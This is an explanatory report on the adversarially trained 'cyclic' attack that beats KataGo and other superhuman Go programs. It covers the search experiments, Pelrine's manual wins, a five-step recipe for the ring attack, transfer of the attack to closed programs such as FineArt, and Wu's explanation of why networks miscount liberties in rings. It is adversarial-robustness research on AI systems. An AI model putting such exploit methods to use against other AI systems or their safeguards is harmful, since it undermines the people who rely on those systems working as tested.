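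In some games the estimate first swings back and forth. *Game analysis* describes one in which KataGo, playing White at 4,096 visits, was in a ko fight.

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. Its own estimates were less extreme than KataGo's and changed much more gradually. KataGo's high confidence is therefore poor evidence that a ring is safe, and a sudden drop in that confidence usually comes too late to be a useful warning.

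### What more search can repair

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every continuation to the end and never make a mistake. In practice, search helps if it reaches the capture. The ring then disappears from the simulated board, and the network evaluates a position that KataGo has clearly lost. If the search stops earlier, the ring is still on the board, the network often rates it as safe, and the search includes that wrong value in its averages.

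The number of visits needed to look further ahead grows quickly. Suppose that, at each turn, a tenth of the search goes to the move that leads towards the capture. A particular sequence of three moves then gets one visit in a thousand, a sequence of five gets one in 100,000, and a sequence of nine gets one in a billion. A real search redirects its visits as results come in, so these figures only illustrate how fast the number grows.

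The adversary's falling win rate suggests that search helps KataGo, but Wang and colleagues point out other possible causes. The adversary's sampling search predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more. A victim that searches very deeply may also play differently from the victims the adversary trained against. Or KataGo might build fewer rings without getting any better at judging them.

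To tell these explanations apart, Pelrine took positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found its last chance to win in each. The team then gave KataGo more search in those positions and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. Pelrine chose the first ten positions because they had clear right and wrong moves. In another six, only three moves separated the last chance from the capture.

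| Visits | First ten positions solved | Six three-move positions solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo still preferred a losing move in one of the first ten positions and a move that only delayed the outcome in another. It solved the last of the three-move positions at 2.5 million visits, but not at one million. In these tests no adversary had to predict KataGo's moves and the ring was already on the board, so the improvement came from better play by KataGo. The sample is small, but it shows that a feasible amount of search can correct many of these mistakes.

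These traps were relatively easy, however. They came from a version of the adversary trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. Pelrine compared 25 wins by this version with 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. The average distance between the last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. Six of the earlier wins had a distance of just three moves, while none of the later ones had fewer than five. By training against stronger search, the adversary had apparently learned to set traps that were harder to find.

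The team then took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it one billion visits in each, but it still chose a losing move in all five. One billion visits is about a hundred times the search that programs typically use in tournaments against each other, so faster hardware is unlikely to solve the problem soon. More search makes the attack less reliable and would spare an ordinary user some losses, but a well-trained adversary can still set traps that the search misses.

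### A weak player that beats KataGo

The cyclic adversary is still a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the passing adversary, also beat the final cyclic adversary twice, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, according to the website's page *Human games*. His margins against the passing adversary had been more than 250 points, so the cyclic one was harder to beat.

The team also put the adversary on the public Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu. Kyu grades run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, with the stronger dan grades above them, so 17 kyu is a novice's rank. This completes the loop that Wang and colleagues were looking for, with human amateurs as the third player.

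In these games, the adversary planned as though its human opponents would play like KataGo without search. It might have done better with an accurate model of them, but Wang and colleagues doubted that it would have won many more games, because its attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

The attacking program gains little from search. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600. It wins by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudges, though it often plays those positions badly itself. Pelrine examined ten of its losses to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, a ring had formed, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the program could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have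 detected the danger, but those were also ordinary moves for a player finishing off a game it expects to win.

The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let the ring escape. When the team gave it the recursive search, which simulates KataGo's own search, it found the right move in all five positions. Simulating 10 visits was enough in two of them, while the hardest needed 100,000. If the adversary had won those five games, its record would have been 46 out of 50 instead of 41, so the measured win rate understates how vulnerable KataGo was at that setting.

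The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which the team ran at superhuman settings. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still planning as if it faced KataGo.

An experienced Go player in the LessWrong discussion had watched many of these games and thought the other programs misjudged the same final positions just as badly. The adversary had memorised ways of building a ring that depended on KataGo's habits, and another program could accidentally disrupt them by playing a different, equally good move. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often gave the win away several times before capturing the ring, because KataGo rarely punished those mistakes during training. A person who understood the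 plan could avoid such mistakes and adapt to whatever the opponent played.

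## People carry out the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, worked out the adversary's plan by studying its game records, then used that plan against Go programs with no computer help during play. The longest series was on the public server KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo unconnected to the researchers. The bot was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest then available on the server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one loss, according to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

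JBXKata005's rank does not show how deeply it searched, so games at known settings are better evidence that a person can beat a superhuman program this way. Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, nearly 800 times the level at which the 2022 network becomes superhuman. In that game KataGo used a newer network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, and the researchers expected it to be at least as strong as the one they had attacked. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separate open-source program, at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. The researchers published an example game against each program at 100,000 visits but no win rate, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is at that setting.

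Pelrine also won handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. He gave JBXKata005 three, five and then nine stones, and won every time. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine. Ordinary good play could not have overcome that head start, so these wins must have come from a very large error by the bot. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement was full of gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its stones safe or captured some of the stones around them. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

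### The procedure

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a recipe for the attack, and Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's method in similar terms. Together they come to this:

1. Build a small group in an area the program is likely to surround, preferably with just enough room to make two eyes.
2. Let the program surround it. Meanwhile, place stones loosely around the program's surrounding stones, so that they cannot connect to the rest of its position.
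3. Once the program's stones have closed into a ring, start filling the ring's liberties.
4. Make the capture unavoidable before the program starts to defend.
5. Throughout, hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will decide the game.

If the inner group has two eyes, the program cannot save its ring by capturing the stones inside. But the inner group does not have to be alive. The attacker can also start from stones that look dead and begin the encirclement later, as the trained adversary often did.

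The fourth step goes against a Go player's usual habits. A player who counts the liberties may find that the program would win the capturing race if it answered every move. The LessWrong post recommends starting the race anyway, because the program tends to play small, safe moves elsewhere, as Go programs do when they rate their position as far ahead. Each of those moves gives the attacker a free turn. The attacker still has to recognise which of the program's threats need an answer.

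Pelrine's published game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows the steps in order. By move 36, Pelrine, playing White, had a small group to the right of centre in the upper part of the board, as bait. By move 95, he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, and a strong human might have done the same. By move 122, White had surrounded the ring, but KataGo could still have saved it. It did not react in time. By move 210, about 44 turns later for each player, none of KataGo's stones in the upper right could escape, and it resigned.

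The game against Leela Zero shows how much judgement the attack can require. After move 95, Pelrine had a safe move that would have connected White's stones, but chose a riskier one to complete the encirclement. At move 156, Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the groups around it. It missed the chance and resigned at move 199.

### How strong a player it takes

Pelrine is an amateur, as news reports said, but a strong one. The Financial Times placed Pelrine one level below the top amateur rank. The LessWrong post gives the rank as 6 dan, based on Pelrine's record in the American Go Association's database, and compares it to an international master in chess. Such a player is well below the best professionals but would beat nearly everyone at an ordinary Go club. Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult"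 to learn.

Weaker players have had some success. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player called gennan mentioned that someone ranked 5 kyu on the Online Go Server had reported a successful attack two months earlier. That rank is about ten grades below Pelrine's, roughly the level of a middling club player. The report is second-hand and describes one success, and gennan did not mention how much search KataGo used. It suggests that a non-expert can win this way at least once, but it gives little indication of how often such a player would succeed against a deep search.

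Nobody seems to have tested how well a complete beginner can carry out the ring attack. The novice on the research team who failed to beat KataGo by hand was copying the earlier passing trick. The trained adversary is also a novice by rank, but it can search ahead using KataGo's own network. A human attacker doesn't have that help and needs ordinary skills instead, such as keeping a group alive in a small space and noticing when an encirclement is about to break.

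Other players soon took up the attack. In April 2023, Nick Sibicky, who teaches Go on YouTube, demonstrated it in a video that the MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) shared. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving them nine stones. On the Online Go Server's forum, players discussed the attack in a thread jokingly titled *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, because anyone who could repeat it against highly ranked bots would quickly climb the rankings. One participant had already noticed people using it on Fox, another Go server.

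### Other programs have the same weakness

The trained adversary had won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. A commenter on the LessWrong post took this to mean that the attack exposed a problem with KataGo rather than with Go programs in general. Tony Wang replied that for a player as weak as the adversary, even these win rates were far too high to come from ordinary play.

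The Elo scale shows why. A player who wins a fraction p of their games is below their opponent by

400 × log₁₀((1 − p) / p) points.

A win rate of 3.5% corresponds to a rating gap of about 576 points. A person who won that often against the world's top-ranked player, then rated 3,828, would be rated around 3,250 and rank among the top 250 in the world. ELF is stronger than any human, so the adversary would rank at least that high if judged only by its results against ELF, but Wang, a novice, had beaten the adversary twice.

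Luck cannot explain the wins either. If the adversary were 2,000 points weaker than ELF, it would win about one game in 100,000, and its chance of winning even one of 142 would be about one in 700. The 2,000-point figure is generous, since even a weak professional is more than 1,000 points below the best human. With so few games, the adversary's true win rate against ELF could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, but even 1% would correspond to a gap of only about 800 points. Wang added that the adversary had won these games by capturing rings, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

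The opponents also played at full strength. ELF used its final network and 80,000 search steps a move, and Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits. At these settings, both won most of their games against KataGo's 2022 network at 128 visits.

Pelrine's six wins in nine games against Leela Zero suggest that the adversary's 6% win rate understates Leela Zero's weakness. The two results are not directly comparable, because Leela Zero searched less against Pelrine, and Pelrine is a much stronger player than the adversary. Still, a person could adapt to Leela Zero's replies, while the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

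In the LessWrong discussion, Wu reported testing Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, on positions with rings. All three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. Wang also pointed to a Bilibili video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, made the same mistake. Wang acknowledged that misjudging a prepared position does not prove that an opponent could create it in a game starting from an empty board. Wang and colleagues report in the final version of their paper that other people had by then done this by hand against FineArt and the open-source programs ELF, Leela Zero and Sai.

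FineArt matters here because the public cannot download it and train an adversary against it. Pelrine and the players who followed needed neither access to a program's network while playing nor many practice games against it. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one, and people had already done this with Go programs.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

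Three years later, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) wrongly reported that Shin was the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten it in 2022. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) claimed only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap.

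Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, even with his two-stone handicap (이, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, 2026). He won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points after nearly five hours (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026), and the third on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves (강, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, 2026).

The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The evidence about hardware is weaker. According to a machine-written summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Even in 20 seconds, four such cards should allow thousands of visits, so KataGo was probably well above human strength.

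Shin's style was almost the opposite of the ring attack, in which the attacker gives up a large part of the board and relies on one huge capture. In the second game he settled much of the board in the opening with the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. 羊城晚报 reported him saying afterwards that the opening had gone to plan, but that at one point in the middle game he had thought he was losing. The newspaper added that strong players facing a program mostly have to avoid fights to keep their head start.

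Shin most likely won through ordinary strength and a handicap rather than an exploit. During a ring attack, KataGo typically estimates that it is almost certain to win until just before the capture. In the second game, however, Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 89%, according to the DoNews summary. In the third it reached 99%, and DoNews' *申真谞2比1逆转击败KataGo夺冠* (2026) identifies move 80 as the point where he secured the advantage. These figures come from machine-written summaries, but they match the newspapers' accounts of a player protecting a lead. Two details might still suggest an exploit. Shin captured a large white group in the second game, though none of the match reports describes it as a ring. The Flying Dagger was also once a known weak point of Go programs, but KataGo's developers had added many of its variations to the training.

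Shin therefore needed a head start against KataGo, while a strong amateur had given a KataGo-based bot nine stones and won. But Shin faced a different program from the one Pelrine beat, because KataGo's training had included ring positions since December 2022. So the comparison does not show that Shin could have won more easily by building rings.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post argued from Pelrine's wins that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. It originally also called Go "unsolved", but several readers objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go on a full board. The author changed the wording but kept the main argument that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it.

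One commenter replied that people had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found, using a substantial fraction of the computing power that went into KataGo. The author compared this to preparing for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The author thought that if a player won by using a flaw their computer had found in one of Carlsen's favourite openings, nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, and that the same would be true if the idea came from a friend or a book. The commenter answered that it would be much less clear who deserved the credit if the player could test millions of ideas on a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

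The comparison with Carlsen also leaves out that he would learn from the loss. A human champion who lost a large ring would look out for rings in the next game, but JBXKata005 kept losing to the same plan. Pelrine's plan worked from different positions and against different programs, so he was not repeating a memorised sequence of moves, as a chess player does with a prepared opening.

Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman, referring to its average-case performance rather than its worst case. On this view, Pelrine's wins are compatible with Shin's need for a handicap. Shin's match was close to normal play, while Pelrine won by reaching positions that almost never occur unless someone is trying to create them.

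The distinction is useful, but it does not fully answer the post. Someone who hears that a program is superhuman at Go may reasonably conclude that no human can beat it in an even game, and by early 2023 that was false. "Superhuman in normal play" would be more accurate. This is true wherever the strategy came from, because losses to a prepared opponent still count. The strategy's origin does matter to whether people could have found the weakness without a machine. Pelrine's games cannot settle that question, because Pelrine had the adversary's records to learn from.

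## What experts knew before the attack

Pelrine learned the ring attack from a machine's games. Whether people could have found it without the machine depends partly on what Go players and programmers already knew when those games appeared, at the end of November 2022. It is tempting to say that no strong player predicted the exploit, but that runs four predictions together:

1. KataGo has some weakness that a weaker player could exploit.
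2. KataGo misjudges very large groups, or groups that form a ring.
3. An opponent can bring about this misjudgement in a game that starts from an empty board.
4. An opponent who does so will win consistently, even against deep search.

Some people expected Go programs to have some weakness, and KataGo's developer says the problem with cyclic groups first became known in 2020 or 2021. But nobody seems to have expected that an opponent could force the error, let alone win nine games in ten by doing so.

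### Weaknesses already on the list

Go programmers already knew of some weaknesses in their programs. Wang and colleagues list them in their paper, drawing largely on conversations with David Wu, KataGo's creator.

One example is the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. A group in atari has only one move to escape, and the attacker then has only one move that puts it in atari again. The pattern repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The fleeing group dies if it runs into the edge or enemy stones, but if it reaches friendly stones it escapes, usually leaving the attacker's position badly damaged. Programs misjudged ladders even with thousands of search steps per move. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by writing separate code that works out ladders and gives the network the result.

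Programs also sometimes failed to detect that one side could capture something on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations, which an intermediate human would have judged correctly. Wu again addressed the problem by hand, giving KataGo's network liberty counts as input. Including Flying Dagger variations in KataGo's training was another manual fix, needed because such openings contain strange but essential moves.

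Mirror play, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board, has no such remedy. It occasionally beats KataGo, but over a long game KataGo usually comes across a good move that also breaks the symmetry. A participant in the Online Go Server thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* recalled that computer Go championships always included mirror-playing entrants, which never won and rarely came last.

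Some people had used weaknesses like these on purpose. Contributors to the same thread recalled a program that used an odd opening called the Black Hole to win many games on a server for Go programs. A former moderator described a cheat who, a couple of years earlier, had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and used it from several accounts. Another player claimed to have discovered the passing trick against Leela Zero more than a year before the researchers published it, and someone else mentioned specialists who could force Leela Zero into ladders. These are anecdotes, but the idea of steering a program into a mistake was clearly familiar.

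As far as the researchers knew, no earlier exploit had consistently beaten top programs when they searched deeply. Tony Wang made this claim in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, excluding attacks that simply repeat a fixed sequence. A player could already find a game that a bot had lost and replay the key moves, but that stops working when the bot varies its play.

Michael Dennis's hand-made position, in which Black only has to keep some columns of stones connected, inspired the project but fell short in a different way. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time, according to the final version of the paper, which revised an earlier figure of 48%. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black has to correctly answer every threat to cut over a long stretch. If White makes 20 such threats and Black has a 2.5% chance of missing each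 one, Black survives them all only about 60% of the time.

The position shows that KataGo can fail at a task that is trivial for a human, but someone had to set it up first. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about Lan and others, who in the same year made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two chosen moves to a position. One of those moves would have to be a bad move by KataGo itself, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win more easily in other ways.

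### What KataGo's developer knew about rings

The clearest early warning with a firm date is *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. It calls large-scale fights and blind spots for unusual shapes "known weaknesses" of otherwise superhuman programs, and says humans sometimes outdid them in such positions. The post also describes how Wu trained KataGo on a single composed problem, number 120 in a Japanese collection from 1713, which many consider the hardest Go problem ever made. According to the post, earlier programs almost completely failed to understand it.

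After a week of training in which about 70% of the games started from the problem, KataGo handled it well and suggested three new moves. Jane Street leaves open whether a more general cure existed. In a footnote, it suggests that the blind spots came partly from training that explored too few strategies, and compares them with the failures of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. The second prediction, in its broad form about large groups, was therefore published three years before the attack, though the post doesn't mention rings.

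Human players had long known that ordinary rules of thumb can fail for rings. A false eye is a point that looks like an eye, but where the opponent can threaten part of the surrounding group and force the group's owner to fill the point. Players usually recognise one from the few stones around it. *False eyes and snakes*, a web page on Go shapes, notes that this can fail when those stones also connect by a detour, because the enemy stones then don't cut them apart. A ring provides such a detour, so it can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape players call a two-headed dragon.

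In a thread started by luigi, *Ars Technica article about go*, apparently in December 2022, Wu wrote that people had found two-headed dragons to be a frequent source of misjudgement by the programs "as of a few years ago". A couple of years earlier, Wu had run the tests in which ELF and Leela Zero misjudged rings. A few months after the comment in luigi's thread, Wu wrote in the thread started by RobertJasiek that the weakness was discovered "in like 2020 or 2021", but did not say by whom.

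Both comments date from after the attack, and neither links to a record of the earlier tests, so the only evidence for the date of those tests is Wu's memory. Still, the two accounts agree, they name the programs Wu tested, and the claim is unflattering to KataGo. It is more likely than not that at least one expert knew about the misjudgement of rings well before the researchers began. Wu is also a reasonably strong player, with a self-described rank of "maybe 2d" (2 dan).

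Wu had also seen that search would not reliably correct a network's mistake of this kind. In the forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), a player showed a large group that KataGo had misjudged. Wu replied on 10 August 2021 (the comments about rings are undated) that when the network's raw judgement is wrong, the search is surprisingly limited in its ability to fix it.

By the end of 2021, Wu probably had two of the main ingredients of the attack, but there is no sign that Wu combined them to predict that somebody could win by building a ring on purpose. Wu called the adversary the first automated attempt to play for such positions. KataGo's training included no ring positions until mid-December 2022, although Wu had already added positions for other blind spots. Wu's stated reason was that professional games contained too few natural examples to train on, so the delay does not necessarily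 mean that Wu saw no serious danger in rings.

Wang and colleagues, who built the attack, write that they learned of this weakness only after training the adversary, and that nobody had known an opponent could exploit it consistently. The adversary's training started from random weights, so the researchers had not given it the idea of a ring either.

### Expecting a weakness without knowing which

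People disagreed about whether KataGo had any serious exploit. Adam Gleave later recalled that about half the people who commented on the project beforehand thought it was extremely unlikely to succeed, while about half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. The team also gave a different account, in which most of the machine-learning experts they consulted expected the project to fail. Nobody kept a count, and Gleave regretted not running even an informal survey.

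Those who were optimistic about an attack had some evidence, though none of it suggested that cyclic groups would be the weakness. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against their own copy of AlphaZero. Another researcher recalled exploiting AlphaZero in a tiny version of connect four in 2018 and expecting the same to be possible in Go. Wang and colleagues reasoned that KataGo must have weak spots because nobody can compute perfect play, but that self-play had probably removed the ones that were easy to find.

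Go players thought about beating KataGo in more traditional terms. In January 2022, the player who had reported the misjudged group in *a rare katago l&d issue* wrote that humans still seemed able to beat the programs occasionally, citing Shin Jin-seo's excellent openings and middle game, with mathematics to help in the endgame. This player expected wins to come from very strong play, which is almost the opposite of what happened. When the passing attack appeared in November 2022, the player who had started the Online Go Server thread wanted to see a "true" attack on KataGo but was not sure that one was possible, and the ring games followed within weeks.

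Someone probably foresaw the underlying error, although it is defensible to say that nobody foresaw that it could be used to force a win consistently.

### Why nobody went further

The best-supported explanation is that rings are rare. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In professional play, a notable case turns up only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. A keen player who goes over ten games a week with KataGo would meet at most one such ring every two years, and KataGo's mistake might well make no difference in that game. Although the figure is an expert's estimate rather than a count, it readily explains why a single player would notice no pattern. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the Go community as a whole, which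 has analysed a great many games with KataGo and similar programs.

Making a ring also involves moves that strong players reject. In the game that Pelrine annotated, the adversary was already far behind by move 9. Perhaps a good player would have abandoned such a plan long before it worked, but this is conjecture, because nobody has shown that any player considered the plan and gave it up. Pelrine's own games also make it less convincing, because his version of the attack starts with a small group that can live and needs far fewer absurd moves. An ordinary player could conceivably have come close to it by accident.

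Most people used KataGo to learn from it, and this affected which of its mistakes they found. According to a participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the positions that Wu added to KataGo's training usually came from professional games in which a human had found a better move than KataGo's analysis did. This is a good way to find errors in positions that strong players reach against each other, but it will hardly ever reveal an error that appears only after one side has played badly for a hundred moves. Another participant had used the same small KataGo network since February 2020, trusted its judgment more than a high-ranking amateur's, and had never met a position like those in the ring games.

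People who suspected an error could be reluctant to trust their own judgment. The misjudged group of August 2021 came from one of KataGo's games against itself, in which Black missed a chance to kill a large white group and then resigned. The player who noticed it had been puzzled by the resignation and called the find accidental. KataGo's analysis put White 30 to 50 points ahead until the player followed the sequence to the end, when the estimate swung to Black. Without that reversal, the player wrote, "I wouldn't have dared to post this". People would be just as reluctant to trust an attack that KataGo rates as hopeless until the last moment.

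Some people were less deferential. The cheat with the passing bot had a reason to look for tricks, as did programmers who entered championships. The website *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021) shows KataGo's moves for the famous problem alongside moves chosen by humans, as part of a long effort to check and correct the program's solution. But that effort covered one fixed position, and most of the deliberate tricks on record targeted weaker or older programs.

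The cyclic adversary also played far more games than a person could, about a million during training. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 270 years to match that, and would lose nearly all of them for most of that time, so no human could have found the attack by the same method. But people may not have needed so many games. Someone who suspected that KataGo misjudged rings could set one up on the board and check the program's evaluation, as Wu did, without playing a game. It is unknown how many full games that person would then have needed to turn the misjudgement into a winning plan.

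Confidence in the programs probably also played a part. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that its author had been "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors had robustly learned what makes a group alive or dead, because these ideas are so basic to the game. Even after seeing the attack, the author assumed that the adversary must be a strong player and that no human could copy it. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine as saying that a human would find the encirclement "quite easy to spot". People who assume that a program has the skills of a human at its level have little reason to test it on something so easy.

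### A champion's testimony

Ke Jie, the winner of eight world titles, lost to AlphaGo in 2017. He had said that the program was too perfect to have any flaws, and that he would have had little confidence even with a three-stone handicap. In August 2026, in a livestream reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people could now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb". The player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and this slowly wears the program down, even when it has nine extra stones. He credited people who had studied how to beat Go programs and used a very weak program to do it. Humans then found they could do the same. The reported remarks do not mention rings, but the weak program and the nine stones match the cyclic attack.

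Ke also claimed that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this bug. Nobody can check that, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. For the same reason, he could not have practised against it as freely as Pelrine could against KataGo.

The report comes from a media account hosted by 凤凰网, and Ke was speaking almost four years after the attack, so it is weak evidence for details. It is better evidence of what a top professional believed. Ke did not claim to have suspected the weakness, he described the discovery as other people's work, and he said it had shaken his view of the programs. He also seemed sure that a professional could use the method once someone explained it.

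### Was it imagination, or motive and time?

Perhaps experts could have found the attack but had no good reason to try, which would make the machine's achievement less impressive. The researchers used more than 2,000 GPU-days on a program built only to beat KataGo, and there is no sign that anyone put comparable effort into searching by hand. A player gains very little by beating a free program with a trick, and the people who understood KataGo best were busy making it stronger.

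Wu's comments support this view. If an expert had already seen that several programs misjudged rings, finding the exploit took more than imagination. Somebody also had to spend weeks trying to form a ring in play, with no assurance that it would work.

The deliberate trick-players had found ladders, mirror play, odd openings and early passes, but apparently not rings. This is only weak evidence on the other side, because there were few of them and few seem to have worked on KataGo with deep search. A proper test would have asked experts for written predictions, then given them KataGo, a fixed number of hours and a reward for breaking it. No study did either. The record shows that people did not find the attack in more than three years of heavy use, but it does not establish that they were unable to, and the implications for testing other systems depend on that distinction.

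### Easy to copy, hard to find

Once the ring games were public, players quickly understood them. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one participant explained, with a few diagrams, that if KataGo's circular group is surrounded from outside and inside, KataGo will not even try to defend it. The participant added that how to make KataGo build the circle in the first place was "another question". Another player got a KataGo bot to give up a large group, but still lost the game because the group was not worth enough. A third soon reported beating a bot that used 50 playouts, or search steps, per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is not yet superhuman at that level, but the player won by hand.

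The difference in difficulty comes mostly from the feedback a player gets along the way. For most players, the obvious way to check whether an unfamiliar plan is working is to look at KataGo's own estimate. During a ring attack, that estimate shows them losing badly until just before the capture. A player who stopped nine-tenths of the way to a ring would have seen no difference between a nearly successful attack and bad play. Even a player who completed a ring could lose the game if they had given away too much elsewhere.

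Seeing a finished game removes most of this uncertainty. The player learns which group to aim for and how large the ring has to be, and learns to ignore KataGo's confidence. They no longer have to search through every kind of bad move for one that happens to work. They still have to surround some stones, keep a few others alive and count points, but Go players practise these skills all the time.

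## Why the programs misjudge rings of stones

Large rings are so rare that players had little chance to notice the error, and this probably also helps explain why the programs make it. But rarity does not explain what goes wrong. KataGo copes with many positions unlike any in its training, yet its mistakes about rings are consistent enough for an amateur to plan a whole game around them. David Wu gave the best-known explanation in February 2023, in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Researchers have since tested part of it, with mixed results.

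### Counting the same liberties again

KataGo's network is mostly convolutional. Each convolutional layer takes grids of numbers laid out like the board and calculates the new number at each point from the old numbers at that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore moves only one point per layer and takes many layers to cross the board. Wu compared this to the game of telephone, where players whisper a message from one person to the next.

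A network could count the liberties of a long chain of stones by keeping a running total in each direction. If the total coming from the east is 3 and a stone has one liberty of its own, the total continuing west is 4. Wu suspects that networks learn something like this method in training, because each layer only has to make one small, local addition.

A running total of the liberties along a row of stones counts each liberty once and ends where the row ends, so a row with three liberties gives 3. If the row is bent into a ring that still has three liberties, the total is 3 after one circuit, but nothing marks the stone where the count started, so it continues and reaches 6 after two. Two circuits of a sixteen-stone ring would take 32 steps, fewer than the 40 blocks of layers in KataGo's 2022 network. In a capturing race, a program that relied on this total would overestimate its remaining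 moves by three and play elsewhere.

This example is only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a total inside KataGo. Wu offered the hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation", but was more than 70% confident that the main reason for the error was the way convolutional networks pass information along, combined with a shortage of examples.

The method would work for ordinary groups because their connections branch like a tree, so a total moving outward along them never returns to a stone it has already passed. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, do form loops, but a few layers can cover the whole ring, and such rings are common in training games.

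Liberties are among the most basic concepts in Go, so some people in the discussion saw the error as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Wu replied that a network could arrive at either of two simple concepts. The correct one is the number of different empty points next to a group. The other adds up the empty points next to each stone, moving from neighbour to neighbour without turning back, with a correction where the group touches the same empty space from several sides. The two agree on almost every group in normal play. To count correctly for rings too, a network would have to record the points it had already visited, which takes extra memory. Programmers who forget to keep such a record make the same mistake, and their code works on branching structures but fails on loops.

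Wu had some indirect evidence for the hypothesis. When Wu edited positions from the attack so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, KataGo stopped misjudging them, even if the inner group was still enclosed. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the stones inside. The post's author had doubted that the hypothesis fully explained the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which the liberties lie inside a group. Wu answered that this supported the hypothesis, since KataGo failed only when a large ring was present.

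Two features of KataGo make the simplest version of the hypothesis hard to accept. First, as Wang and colleagues point out, its network receives liberty counts as inputs, so it would not need to count in a case as simple as the three-liberty ring. If it does count something repeatedly, this is more likely to be a less direct quantity, such as how long a group could survive in a fight. Second, the network is not purely local, because Wu added components that combine information from the whole board in a single layer, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from some time after the attack. These components help with judgments such as who is ahead, but a summary of the whole board does not obviously show which liberties belong to a particular ring.

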